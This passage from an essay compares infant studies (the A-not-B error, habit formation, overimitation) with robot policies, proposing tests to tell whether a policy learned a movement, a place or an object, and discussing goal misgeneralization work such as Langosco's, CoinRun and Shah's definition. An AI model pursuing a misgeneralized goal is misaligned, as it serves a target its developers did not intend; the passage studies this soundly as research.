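Step 3 combines moving the object with changing the arm's starting pose, because the result of either test alone could have more than one explanation. Suppose the butter was always at place A in training.

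| What the policy learned | Arm starts 10 cm further left, butter at A | Usual start, butter moved to B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed movement | Closes 10 cm to the left of A | Closes at A |
| A place | Closes at A | Closes at A |
| An object | Closes at A | Closes at B |

Under Langosco and colleagues' calculation, a policy has a wrong goal only if it heads for A from different starting points. The A-not-B error likewise leaves open whether an infant has the wrong goal or is repeating a movement. The effect of standing infants up suggests that what they store is at least partly a movement.

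Step 4 is harder to carry out on a robot, because a robot doesn't tire of butter. If the policy's weights are fixed, the change can reach it only through its input. Engineers could train a robot to press a red button that opens a drawer of butter and a blue one that opens a drawer of soup, always with the instruction "open a drawer". They would then close both drawers and add "we don't want butter" to the instruction. A policy that connects each button with its result should press the blue one, while a policy that has only learned to press buttons should go on as before. Engineers would also have to check that the policy avoids butter in plain view, to make sure it can act on the new words.

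*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* reports the test on simulated agents. The agents learned to leave a maze by the left exit, and the researchers then switched their goal to the right exit. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps before the switch changed their behaviour at once. Those trained for 320,000 steps behaved more habitually, as the heavily trained rats had.

### Does such a policy have a goal?

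Shah and colleagues avoid the question of whether the system really has a goal. Their definition requires only that the behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, and they state that the system need not represent a goal or want to achieve it. If "go to A" describes a robot's movements from every starting point, an engineer can use that description to predict what the robot will do without knowing what happens inside it.

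*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* goes further by treating goals as something a network can represent internally, either in an explicit estimate of reward or in a less obvious form. The case for this view is that a represented goal would explain why behaviour stays organized when circumstances change. Engineers could also look for such a goal inside the network and perhaps alter it.

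In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the wall while the character ran past it, so no single goal explains the whole system. Research on infants gives another reason for caution about attributing goals. Infants of six and eight months learned that looking at a red disc made a picture appear elsewhere, and they began to look at the right spot before it appeared. Jacquey and colleagues describe a simulation that did the same through simple reinforcement learning, with no goal represented anywhere, so the infants' behavior may not mean that they acted in order to see the picture.

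Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. Kenward and colleagues distinguish between movements organized towards a physical target, which even newborns make, and decisions that choose the target by combining a desire with knowledge of what an action will bring about. π0.5 clearly makes movements of the first kind when it steers the gripper to a place, but nobody has shown that it makes such decisions. If having a goal requires them, a gripper that returns to A has the wrong target, but the robot may not have a goal at all.

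### How far the infant findings reach

The child experiments suggest that a robot policy whose training never required a choice should be the least likely to change its action when the result becomes unwanted. Long training on one task should make a policy even less likely to change, as it did with rats and in the simulated maze. GEN-1.5 improvised more after fewer training updates, which is consistent with this, although improvising is not the same as responding to a change in the value of a result. Five attempts to create habits in adults failed, which is a reason to test the prediction about long training before relying on it.

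Infant research cannot predict which of several cues a policy will follow. π0 and SmolVLA learned from the same demonstrations, but only one of them followed the camera angle, so the cue a policy follows also depends on the model's design and earlier training. The ages at which children pass these tests don't carry over to robots, because nothing in a robot's training corresponds to a child's age. Overimitation may be the least useful guide. If children copy needless steps to fit in, they have a reason that an imitation-trained robot lacks. A robot's needless steps should disappear once its training rewards the result instead of the copying.
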